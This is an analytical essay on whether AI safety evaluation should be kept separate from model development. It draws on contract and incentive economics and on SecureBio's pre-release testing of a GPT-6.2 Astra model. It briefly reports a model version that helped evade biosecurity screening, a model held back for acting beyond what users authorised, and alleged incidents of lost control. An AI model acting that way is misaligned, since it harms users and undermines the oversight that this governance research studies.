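# Separating AI model development from safety evaluation: organisational structure, independence and the incentive to look for risk

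## Who evaluates AI models, and why safety effort is hard to write into a contract

Safety evaluation means finding out what harm an AI model could do and whether the safeguards around it work. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model and decides on its use and release, does much of this work. Private testing groups, contractors and government institutes do some of the rest. The evaluator is whoever gathers and reports the evidence, and can be inside or outside the developer.

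Many industries separate product development from safety evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Moving evaluation outside the developer is difficult because everyone wants the evaluator to put care, time and imagination into looking for dangerous behaviour, but nobody can fully describe that effort in advance or prove afterwards how much of it there was.

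### One model from training to release

GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, went through the usual chain of tasks. OpenAI trained the model and tested it for risks, and its staff had also been using it. A developer's use of a model for its own work, often before public release, is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests of the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI systems.

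SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, also evaluated the model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. The versions it tested shared one checkpoint, a saved state of a model at one point in its training, but had different safeguards. In some, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, so only the model's own training could prevent a harmful answer. An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

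The versions with full production safeguards had refused all along, so SecureBio had found a weak second line of defence. The episode is good evidence that outside testers can prompt changes to a model before release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have missed the problem without them, since its own testers might have found it later or already known of it.

OpenAI published its system card, a developer's account of a model's properties and risks, on the day of release, and SecureBio published its own summary on 2 December. OpenAI based its release decision on thresholds from its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, for abilities dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's verdict that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the "High" thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement.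 OpenAI thus set the thresholds, judged whether its model had crossed them and decided that its safeguards were good enough. It can also decide against release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, partly because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised.

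This division of labour is common. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in November 2026 that the companies that develop the models still do much of the testing themselves. Page counts give some idea of the proportions, though they are a poor measure of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released that September, has two chapters, about fifty pages in total, on whether the model behaves as intended and whether overseers can monitor it. Sections marked as external, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the testing group Apollo Research, fill three or four of those pages.

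Developers also tend to decide when outsiders test their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which says the company will work with third parties if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for outside tests, but it is an internal committee, so that choice is still the developer's.

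### Kinds of evaluator

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) classifies evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the developer. The developer carries out first-party evaluations itself, a contractor carries out second-party evaluations for the developer, and an independent body carries out third-party evaluations. Bommasani and colleagues expect third-party evaluation to draw on far more people, with more varied backgrounds, than any company could employ. They also want it to be free of commercial and contractual ties.

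That last condition is hard to meet. A nonprofit that tests an unreleased model has usually agreed terms with the developer first, yet people in the field still call it a third party. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, has tried to set limits on such ties in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside a developer. The Forum rules out evaluation bodies that a leading AI company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. It also rules out any payment that depends on the findings, and asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, meaning that they decide what a report says and whether to publish it.

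An audit covers more than a test of one model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to check whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. SecureBio tested how GPT-6.2 Astra responds to dangerous requests. An auditor would check whether OpenAI followed its own framework and actually ran the monitoring it described, and would want to read internal records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues think testing models alone is insufficient because harm can also arise from an organisation's security and decision-making, even if no customer ever uses the model.

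Designing a test, running it and interpreting the result are different jobs. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues observe in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that these jobs overlap, since interpreting a result properly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. An outsider who runs a test designed by the developer therefore adopts the developer's view of what to look for.

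### What a contract can and cannot require

Economists study such relationships as principal-agent problems, in which a principal relies on a better-informed agent to do something. With hidden action, also called moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does. With hidden information, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as what the job costs. Safety evaluation involves both, because a customer or public authority cannot see how hard a developer's testers searched for faults and does not know what the developer's engineers noticed during training. If the developer hires an outside evaluator, it in turn cannot see how hard the evaluator searches, and the evaluator has to look for faults without knowing what the model's makers know.

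An action is observable if the parties can tell whether it happened, and verifiable if they could prove it to a court or another outsider. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls a matter non-contractible if nobody can observe it, or if those who enforce the contract cannot verify it at reasonable cost. A tester's colleagues may know that she made little effort, but a judge a year later would have to infer her effort from a long list of prompts and answers and the testimony of each side's expert witness.

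A contract might require 500 hours of testing for biological misuse. Timesheets and server logs can show that the hours were worked, but no record can reliably show how hard the testers tried to find the model's worst behaviour, so a contract cannot usefully require that effort. One team might spend its 500 hours running a familiar set of questions at the default settings. Another might reword its requests, give the model tools, and investigate an odd answer for 120 hours before understanding it. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that this second kind of work, which they call capability elicitation, can reveal abilities that a model's developers did not expect. Yet if both teams find nothing alarming, their reports may look much the same, and a reader may not be able to tell whether the model is safe or the testers didn't search hard enough.

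Paying evaluators for results does not solve this either. A bonus for every danger found gives them a reason to exaggerate small ones, and a bonus for a clean report gives them a reason to stop looking. Real accidents would eventually show which evaluators are good, but the worst harms may be so rare that a careless evaluator goes unnoticed for years.

Test prompts, team size and refusal rates are easier to verify than effort, but a developer can deliver 10,000 prompts, a team of fifty and a refusal rate of 99 per cent without searching seriously for risk. Business Standard describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gives examples. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on refusals, though a person in distress may need a kind answer and directions to human help. A user who wants to run a romance scam can present it, over several messages,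 as help for a recently widowed relative. No single message looks harmful, so one-message tests would miss the scam however many were run. Counting can also make matters worse, because people work on the number once it becomes the target. Brundage and colleagues list this problem, known as Goodhart's Law, among the hazards of auditing.

Minimum hours and headcounts are still useful, because a search that is too short cannot be a good one and anyone can count a shortfall. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, but got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more.

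### Incomplete contracts and what fills the gaps

A contract is incomplete if it leaves out duties or events because the parties cannot foresee, describe or verify them. Most contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday, for $200. Even this simple order leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

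The economic literature gives several causes of incomplete contracts, and they fit safety testing closely. The parties cannot list the dangerous behaviours of a model that does not exist yet. Writing a clause for each behaviour they can imagine takes time, and enforcing the clauses would take expert evidence and much argument. Some gaps are deliberate. The parties may prefer to settle a point later, when they know more, which makes sense if new versions of the model arrive halfway through the tests. A party may also keep quiet to protect what it knows. A developer whose engineers saw something strange during training has a reason not to propose a clause about it, since the proposal would reveal it.

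Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI alignment. They treat the reward function that guides a system's behaviour as an incomplete contract between designer and machine. The question of who should evaluate models, however, concerns organisations and the people in them.

When a contract leaves a decision open, it often falls to whoever owns the model, so OpenAI, not SecureBio, had the right to decide what to do about the missing refusals. The parties can also assign particular decision rights separately from ownership. A developer might give an evaluator the final say on publication or, a much bigger step, a veto over release.

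Reputation fills gaps in a contract because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe relational contracts, which people enforce by shaming a partner who acts in bad faith or by ending a valuable relationship. A developer that hides a danger may lose customers, and an evaluator that misses one may lose its standing. But the same mechanism also gives evaluators a reason to avoid irritating developers, who may not invite them back.

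Under liability, a court judges a developer's safety effort after harm has occurred. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who alleges some 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court ruling on such a claim still has to judge how much care the company took, though it knows what went wrong. In principle, a developer that paid for all the harm its models caused would search hard for risks without supervision. In a related result from economics, the principal in effect sells the whole project to the agent, who then bears every gain and loss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that this result depends on an agent who is indifferent to risk and not short of money. The second condition may fail for AI developers, because a catastrophe could cost more than any of them owns.

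Professional norms motivate some of the effort that a contract can't secure. A good tester follows up an odd answer at hour 300 because they see it as part of doing the job well. In AI evaluation these norms are new, and evaluators told NPR that there are no settled standards for how they work with developers or what goes into their reports.

### The two concerns

A developer that evaluates its own model has a reason to find few problems. A bad finding can delay a release or force the company to build expensive safeguards, and the developer bears those costs while other people bear much of the risk. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. This pressure can weaken an evaluation even if nobody lies, because effort is hidden and a team can stop after 500 hours with a strange answer still unexplained.

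Developers do have reasons to look for risks. Testing during training lets them fix a fault before it reaches customers, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes act on bad news about its own product. These reasons are stronger for faults that would hurt the developer itself than for harms that fall on third parties or that nobody could trace back to the model.

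A separate evaluator avoids some of the pressure but knows less. Outsiders have typically tested checkpoints through an API, which lets them send requests to a model and read its replies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this makes it difficult to assess whether a developer's internal safeguards and practices are sufficient. Thurnherr and colleagues also note that much of the expertise and data needed to design good tests is in the private sector. An outsider is therefore easier to believe than a well-informed developer, but may have missed something important.

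Outside evaluators may not be fully credible either. An evaluator that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to please them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that it has disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them because it works with their unreleased models and uses their computing power for free. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. Deeper access would narrow the gap in knowledge between evaluators and developers, and in late 2026 OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other groups access to some of its internal systems, according to ITPro. But if a developer can withdraw that access, the evaluator has another reason to avoid offending it.

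## How joining or separating the two tasks changes effort on safety

A developer that evaluates its own models has to divide its staff, computing power and time between making a model more capable and finding out how dangerous it is. Customers and investors can judge much of the work on capability by trying the model, but they can't see how hard the developer searched for risks. Economists have studied this kind of imbalance using teachers, builders and prison managers as examples. Some of their results favour a separate arrangement, in which different organisations develop and evaluate the model, while others favour a joint arrangement, in which one organisation does both.

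### How rewards pull effort away from safety

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Such incentives can also lead to cheating. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

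Earlier theory mostly dealt with a worker who had one task, so the main question was how hard a reward would make that person work. With several tasks, a reward also affects how the worker divides effort between them, and this effect depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Tasks are substitutes if more work on one makes further work on the other harder, as when both use the same limited hours, and complements if it makes work on the other easier. With substitutes, a stronger reward for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from one that is hard to measure.

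A small example shows how this could happen inside an AI developer. An organisation puts effort *a* into capability and effort *s* into safety. It gains *p* from each unit of capability effort, through sales and investment. It values each unit of safety effort at *q*, because it wants to avoid lawsuits or because its staff care about the people a model might harm. The total cost of its effort is

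a²/2 + s²/2 + k·a·s

The squared terms mean that each further unit of effort on a task has a higher cost than the last. The number *k*, between −1 and 1, describes how effort on one task affects the cost of effort on the other. If *k* is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and each unit of capability effort adds *k* to the cost of the next unit of safety effort. If *k* is negative, they are complements, and capability effort lowers that cost.

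The organisation increases each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. This gives two equations, p = a + k·s for capability and q = s + k·a for safety. Solving them for safety effort gives

s = (q − k·p)/(1 − k²)

If *q* is 1 and *k* is 0.5, safety effort is 0.67 when the reward for capability is 1 and falls to 0 when that reward is 2. The organisation values safety equally in both cases, but at the higher reward each hour of testing would displace too much profitable capability work.

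Now suppose a separate evaluator takes over all the safety work and does no capability work. It cares half as much about safety as the developer does, so it values each unit at 0.5. Its cost is s²/2, so it supplies 0.5 units of safety effort whatever the developer earns from capability. The developer sets its capability effort equal to *p*.

| Reward for capability | Capability effort, joint | Safety effort, joint | Capability effort, separate | Safety effort, separate |
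|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Separating the two tasks produces more safety effort once the reward for capability exceeds 1.25. An evaluator can therefore put more effort into safety than a developer that cares about it twice as much, because the evaluator has nothing more profitable to do. If the evaluator valued safety at only 0.25, the threshold would rise to 1.625.

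The example may overstate the benefit of separation. It treats an hour of an outsider's work as equal to an hour of the developer's, although outsiders usually know less about the model. It also ignores how extra capability effort affects risk. At a reward of 1.25, both arrangements produce the same safety effort, but the developer works harder on capability when the tasks are separate. If more capable models are also more dangerous, the same amount of testing has to cover more risk.

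In another respect, the example underestimates safety effort under separation, because a developer can continue its own safety work alongside an outside evaluator. At a reward of 1, the developer would supply effort of 0.67 and the evaluator 0.5, for a total of 1.17. This total assumes that neither reduces its effort because the other is also looking for risks, a problem economists study in models of information gathering.

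The sign of *k* matters most. If *k* is zero, the joint organisation always supplies one unit of safety effort, and handing the work to a less concerned evaluator halves it. If *k* is −0.5, the joint organisation supplies 2 units when the reward for capability is 1 and 2.67 when it is 2, so a larger reward for capability produces more safety effort. Some safety work probably fits this second case, since a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Long searches for rare and catastrophic behaviour look more like substitutes for capability work, because they take up computing power and expert time and may delay a launch without improving anything a customer would notice.

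Competition between developers can raise the reward for capability. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper in which Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). In their model, as more firms join, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. In the example's terms, a crowded race raises *p*, which strengthens the case for a separate evaluator.

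Their model also suggests other remedies. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower, safer development, its rivals should slow down too. With few competitors, extra resources can improve safety because a firm with more to spend can afford both development and safety work. These results are deduced from assumptions about a race in which coming first is hugely valuable, not from data on how AI companies divide their budgets.

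### Weaker rewards and separate jobs

The example takes the reward for capability as given. Holmstrom and Milgrom ask what reward an employer should choose if it can measure only one of two useful tasks. Their formula for the best payment per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how the worker's costs rise with effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces, which is *k* in the example above. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the error in the measurement. A higher value of either weakens the best reward, because a bonus based on a noisy measure makes the worker's income depend on luck.

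With perfect measurement, the denominator is 1. Suppose each unit of either task is worth 2 to the employer, and *k* is 0.5. The best reward is then 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the employer should pay the worker only half of what the measured work is worth, to protect effort on the other task.

A fixed payment can work better than a bonus when only part of a job can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. If the contractor can move time freely between punctuality and care, he will respond to a bonus for punctuality by spending all his time on that. If a job done without any care is also worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that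 people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as testers with strong professional norms might.

Customers, investors and rivals mostly determine a developer's reward for capability, so nobody sets it the way an employer sets a contractor's fee. These groups have no particular reason to hold the reward down for the sake of safety testing. A government could reduce it by taxing or delaying releases, but that would be much less precise than adjusting a contractor's fee. Where the reward is hard to change, the employer or government can still change who does which task.

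Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer dividing many small tasks between two equally able people should give one person all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest. The person with the easily measured tasks should get stronger rewards and more work than the other. The employer can then pay well for results without drawing anyone away from work that it can't measure.

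In an AI company, this advice would mean strong rewards for the people who improve benchmark scores and launch products, and steady pay for the people who look for dangers. The advice only calls for separate jobs, so a developer could follow it by setting up its own evaluation team, as long as launch bonuses and promotions did not bring back the same pressure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper also contains an argument for employing people whose work is hard to measure. It cites research on electronics companies, many of which used employed salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an employed sales force was how difficult it was to measure each person's sales. One explanation is that salespeople also build customer goodwill, which belongs to the company and is hard to measure. Salaried employees have time to build it, but commission gives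 independent representatives a reason to pursue the next sale instead.

Employing people on a steady salary protects work that is hard to measure only when the employer wants that work done. The electronics company wants its salespeople to build goodwill and suffers if they don't. An AI developer may be less keen for its evaluators to succeed, since what they find can delay its product. The electronics example therefore doesn't show that AI evaluators should be employees.

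Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend tighter limits on side activities when an employer can't measure someone's main work. A salesperson on commission can safely have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary, because the salesperson loses commission by spending time on other business. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against evaluators doing other significant business with a leading AI company similarly limits side activities, although it is meant to protect their judgement rather than their working hours.

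Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up tasks. A factory worker can always trade care for speed, so the employer can't make one person responsible for output and another for quality. Much safety work has the same problem, because the people who build a model also choose its training data and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio could report that GPT-6.2 Astra was missing refusals, but only OpenAI could change the model. An outside organisation can take over much of the search for faults, but the developer still has to do most of the work of preventing and repairing them.

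### Why a builder should sometimes also operate

Separation has a drawback that the effort example leaves out, because choices at one stage can make the next stage easier or harder. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, studies this using the example of a government that needs a prison. The government can contract with one firm to build the prison and another to run it, or it can sign a single contract, a form of public-private partnership, that makes the builder responsible for both.

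The builder can make two investments that the contract neither requires nor forbids. A quality investment, *i*, produces a more pleasant and better-designed building, which improves the service and lowers the cost of running it. A cost-cutting investment, *e*, lowers running costs but makes the service worse. Hart's example is an electric fence that makes escapes less likely and lets the operator hire fewer guards, though this may not be the kind of prison the government had in mind. The operator can observe both investments, but neither is verifiable. In symbols, the benefit to society and the cost of running the prison are

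B = B₀ + β(i) − b(e)

C = C₀ − γ(i) − c(e)

The quality investment improves service by β and saves γ, while cost cutting does damage *b* and saves *c*. Hart assumes that cost cutting is never worthwhile for society once its damage and its own expense are counted.

A builder with a separate contract receives a fixed price and has no interest in what happens after construction, so it builds the cheapest prison the contract allows. It makes neither of two investments that would lower running costs, one of which also improves quality while the other harms it. A builder that also operates the prison pays the running costs, so it makes any investment that saves more than it costs. It spends more on quality, but still too little, because it ignores the benefit to society. It also does too much of the harmful cost cutting, because it ignores the damage.

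In an invented example, a better layout costs $1 million, saves $3 million in running costs and is worth another $2 million to society, for a net gain of $4 million. The fence costs $1 million, saves $2 million in wages and does $1.5 million of damage to the service, for a net loss of $0.5 million. A builder that also operates the prison makes both changes, so society gains $3.5 million compared with using a separate builder, which makes neither. If the fence did $6 million of damage, its net loss would be $5 million, and society would be $1 million better off with separate contracts.

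The better choice therefore depends on whether the government can describe the building or the service well in a contract. Separate contracts are better when the building is easy to specify and the service isn't, because the contract already secures a good building and separation removes the incentive to cut corners on the service. A single contract is better when the government can measure the service but can't easily specify the building. Hart tentatively places prisons and schools in the first category. He suggests a single contract may suit hospitals, because they are very complex buildings and there may be reasonable ways to measure how well patients are treated.

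*Building and Managing Facilities for Public Services* (Bennett and Iossa, 2002) gives a similar rule for the same choice, based on the externality between the two stages, meaning the effect of building work on later costs that a separate builder would ignore. One firm should always do both jobs if better building work lowers later costs, but separate firms tend to be better if it raises them. The published version (Bennett and Iossa, 2006) also covers who should own the facility and what happens when the contract ends. The answers depend heavily on how specialised the facility is and how uncertain the demand for its services is.

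The economists Martimort and Pouyet find that when the parties can write contracts on performance, joining the design and operation of a facility is better if good design saves on operating costs, and separating them is better if it doesn't. When contracts are incomplete, a positive effect of one stage on the other favours a public-private partnership only if the private benefits of owning the facility are small enough.

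### Cost cuts that break no contract

A firm can meet every term of its contract and still provide a poor service. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines this problem by comparing a prison run by a government employee with one run by a private contractor. Both managers can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs at the expense of quality, and the contract is too vague to prevent either.

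The contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone, for example by hiring fewer or cheaper guards, but has to negotiate with the government to be paid for improving quality. In the model, the two sides split the gain from that improvement equally. The employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of change and has less bargaining power, because the government can often hire somebody else to carry out the employee's idea.

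The contractor keeps looking for savings until another dollar of effort saves only one more dollar, or c′(e) = 1. The best stopping point for society comes earlier, when the savings from another dollar of effort, minus the damage to quality, equal one dollar, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The contractor therefore cuts costs too much. The contractor also puts too little effort into improving quality, because half the value of the improvements goes to the government. The employee puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality, because the government receives at least half of every gain.

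Hart and colleagues conclude that the private contractor always has lower costs, but its quality may be higher or lower. Private provision is better if cost cutting does little damage to quality. Public provision is better if the damage almost cancels the savings and government employees are about as good as the contractor at finding improvements, or if improvements hardly matter. These results assume a government that acts in the public interest. Corrupt politicians may privatise too much in return for bribes, and politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs may privatise too little.

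In AI evaluation, the worrying ways to cut costs are running shorter tests, using familiar questions and not following up strange results. A developer in charge of its own evaluation can do all of this without breaking a promise to test its models. Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the money it saves, though they acknowledge that the opposite could happen. It easily could in AI, where skipping a week of tests might save a developer a few million dollars but leave in place a fault that does far more harm.

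In their model, handing evaluation to an organisation with weak incentives also has a disadvantage. Such an organisation has little reason to cut corners, but also little reason to invent better tests. A developer that can use a new testing method on every future model may be more willing to pay for it. If evaluation methods need to improve quickly, a careful public body that keeps using old tests could produce worse evaluations than a developer with mixed motives.

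Competition can solve the quality problem if customers can judge what they are buying, because a contractor who cuts quality then has to accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues show that under perfect competition private suppliers would make the right choices. AI customers can compare how well models write or program, so competition should improve those qualities, but they can't easily compare the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon. Most victims would not be customers, so they could not punish the developer by buying from someone else.

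### How far the results apply to AI evaluation

The theory of several tasks applies most directly to AI development. It assumes only that a developer's capability work and safety work compete for the same resources, and that outsiders can reward capability more accurately than safety. Both assumptions are plausible for much of the testing before a release. Under them, safety effort falls as capability becomes more rewarding, even if everyone involved is honest and careful. This conclusion would not hold for safety work that also improves the product, which a developer has good reasons to keep close to its engineers.

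Hart's argument for joining the two tasks fits AI less well, because an evaluator does not operate the model. The operator of a badly designed prison pays higher running costs for years. An evaluator testing a badly designed model may have more work, but it does not pay for later accidents. The developer is usually closer to the prison operator, since it runs the model on its own computers, answers complaints and repairs faults. Most AI companies already both build and operate their models, which gives them a reason to fix problems that would be expensive later. Using an outside evaluator does not remove that reason, because the developer still runs the model.

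A smaller part of the argument does carry over. A developer can make a model easier to evaluate by saving checkpoints, keeping good records or building tools that reveal what the model is doing. If it also pays for the evaluation, it benefits from the work this saves. If a separate organisation pays, the developer may not bother, just as a separate builder ignores the cost of running the prison. But a joint organisation can also reduce its evaluation costs by evaluating less. Hart's rule favours separation when no contract can describe the later service, which is true of evaluation. However, the rule is clearest when a contract can describe the earlier product well, and nobody can fully specify a safe model either. The theory therefore gives no general answer, and the choice depends on whether more harm comes from separate developers failing to prepare models for evaluation or from joint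 organisations testing too little.

Harm to outsiders further weakens the case for joining the two tasks. A builder that also operates a prison considers its own running costs but still ignores the benefit to society. Likewise, an AI developer that also evaluates safety will consider refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, but not damage it never pays for. This problem is extreme in the race model. According to the University of Chicago, a catastrophe would hurt every firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so a firm may keep racing even when it expects the outcome to be bad overall. If it stayed out, it would give up its chance of winning and still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by the others.

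A separate AI evaluator takes account of harm to outsiders only if its mission, its funding or the law gives it a reason to. It also needs some control over the terms of its work, which SecureBio lacked when it got less time than agreed to test GPT-6 Astra. In the prison model, the government protects quality because it has both the reason and the control, since it acts for society and an employee needs its permission to cut costs.

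Evaluation also differs from teaching or building because it mainly produces information, which helps only if it changes what somebody does. An extra hour spent teaching creative thinking, by contrast, may help a pupil directly. In the example, the separate evaluator's 0.5 units of safety effort would do little good if the developer could ignore the report, whereas a developer's own testers may be able to get a fault repaired the same day.

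## Whether one searcher or two find more about a model's risks

In the previous section's effort model, every unit of safety work was valuable, but a search for dangers can find nothing. Several economists have studied work that has only a chance of revealing something. They disagree about whether one party or two should do it, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a searcher's pay can depend on and who acts on the findings.

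### Why two opposing findings look like none

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might hire two people to argue opposite cases instead of one person to examine both. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the theory and then extends it. In the theory, a decision-maker can choose option A, option B or the status quo. Evidence for A may or may not exist, and likewise for B. For an AI model, A could mean restricting it, B releasing it more widely than planned, and the status quo releasing it with the usual safeguards.

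Looking for one kind of evidence, either of danger or of safety, has a fixed cost and succeeds with probability *x*. Searchers can't forge or hide what they find, and the decision-maker can see it, but nobody can prove to a court what a searcher found or how hard they looked. Pay can therefore depend only on the decision. It also can't be negative, so searchers can't be fined. The decision-maker restricts the model if she sees only evidence of danger and releases it more widely if she sees only evidence of safety. If she sees both or neither, she keeps to the status quo.

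Suppose one evaluator has to do two searches, each of which costs him 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Paying him for the status quo would reward him for not searching, so he gets a reward only if the decision moves away from it. His chance of the reward is 0.3 with one search and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 with two, because exactly one of the two must succeed. The second search costs 1 and adds only 0.12 to his chance, so the reward has to be at least 1/0.12 = 8.33 to make it worthwhile. At that reward, his expected pay is 0.42 × 8.33 = 3.5, which is 1.5 more than the two searches cost him. Economists call this excess a rent.

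The extra search adds so little because, if it succeeds, it earns the reward when the other search found nothing but cancels it when the other search also succeeded. It therefore raises the probability of a reward by only x(1 − x) − x², or x(1 − 2x), so the reward must be 1/(x(1 − 2x)).

Now suppose two evaluators, or advocates, each look for one kind of evidence, and each gets a reward only if the decision goes their way. An advocate wins if her own search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her search costs 1, so she needs a reward of 1/0.21 ≈ 4.76 to break even on average. The expected cost of both advocates is 2.

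| Chance that a search succeeds | Reward for one evaluator | Expected pay, one evaluator | Reward for each advocate | Expected pay, two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.50 | 2.25 | 11.11 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 8.33 | 3.50 | 4.76 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 12.50 | 6.00 | 4.17 | 2 |
| 0.5 | No reward works | – | 4.00 | 2 |

Once each search succeeds at least half the time, a second search is at least as likely to cancel the evaluator's reward as to earn it, so no reward of this kind will make one evaluator do both searches. At the other end of the table, where findings are rarest, a single evaluator costs only an eighth more than two advocates, because two rare findings hardly ever occur together. The argument for advocates is therefore weakest for rare dangers, which safety evaluators worry about most.

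In another respect, the table overstates how well the single evaluator would do, because he has to decide on both searches before he knows the result of either. If he could search in stages, he would stop as soon as he found evidence of danger, since evidence of safety could only lose him the reward. If he could hide evidence, he would do so whenever he found both kinds.

AI evaluators couldn't easily adopt this pay scheme, because the AI Evaluator Forum rules out payment that depends on findings, and a bonus for every restricted model would come very close to that. But people can have a stake in a decision even if no contract pays them for it. Product managers with shares in a developer gain from a launch, and a group known for exposing dangerous models may gain standing when its findings lead to a restriction. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research* that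 also allows pay to depend on the information itself, concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when each argues for one side. Dur and Swank (2001), in *Producing and Manipulating Information*, likewise find that policymakers may prefer an adviser who cares about the outcome to a consultant motivated only by profit.

On this view, an evaluator's strong opinions about AI risk can be useful because they give the evaluator a reason to keep looking. However, the advocates in the theory argue before a decision-maker who wants the right answer, whereas an AI developer usually both argues for release and decides on it. The developer still makes that decision when an outside critic is added to argue the other side.

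### Searching in turn

Rivals who search at the same time can also discourage each other. Beniers and colleagues show this by dividing the search into two periods. Suppose each kind of evidence exists with probability 0.6 and, if it exists, one period of searching finds it half the time. An advocate has a 0.3 chance of finding evidence in the first period. If she finds nothing, she has more reason to think there is nothing to find, and her chance in the second period falls to 0.21.

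If an advocate's opponent finds evidence in the first period, she can no longer win. She can at best return the decision to the status quo, so she will stop searching unless she is also paid for that outcome. To keep both advocates searching, the decision-maker has to offer 4.67 for the status quo and 9.33 for a win. But paying for the status quo again rewards people who haven't searched. Each advocate now expects to earn 4.67 for work that costs her 1.7 on average.

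Having the advocates take turns solves this problem. One searches in the first period, and the other searches in the second for a reward that depends on what the first found. If the first advocate succeeded, the second earns her reward by restoring the status quo. Otherwise, she earns it by winning. Neither receives a rent. However, each side gets only one period and finds half of the evidence that exists, whereas it would find three quarters in two periods. The decision-maker can give each side two periods, but then the process takes twice as long, and the falling chance of success means that a rent returns, though a smaller one.

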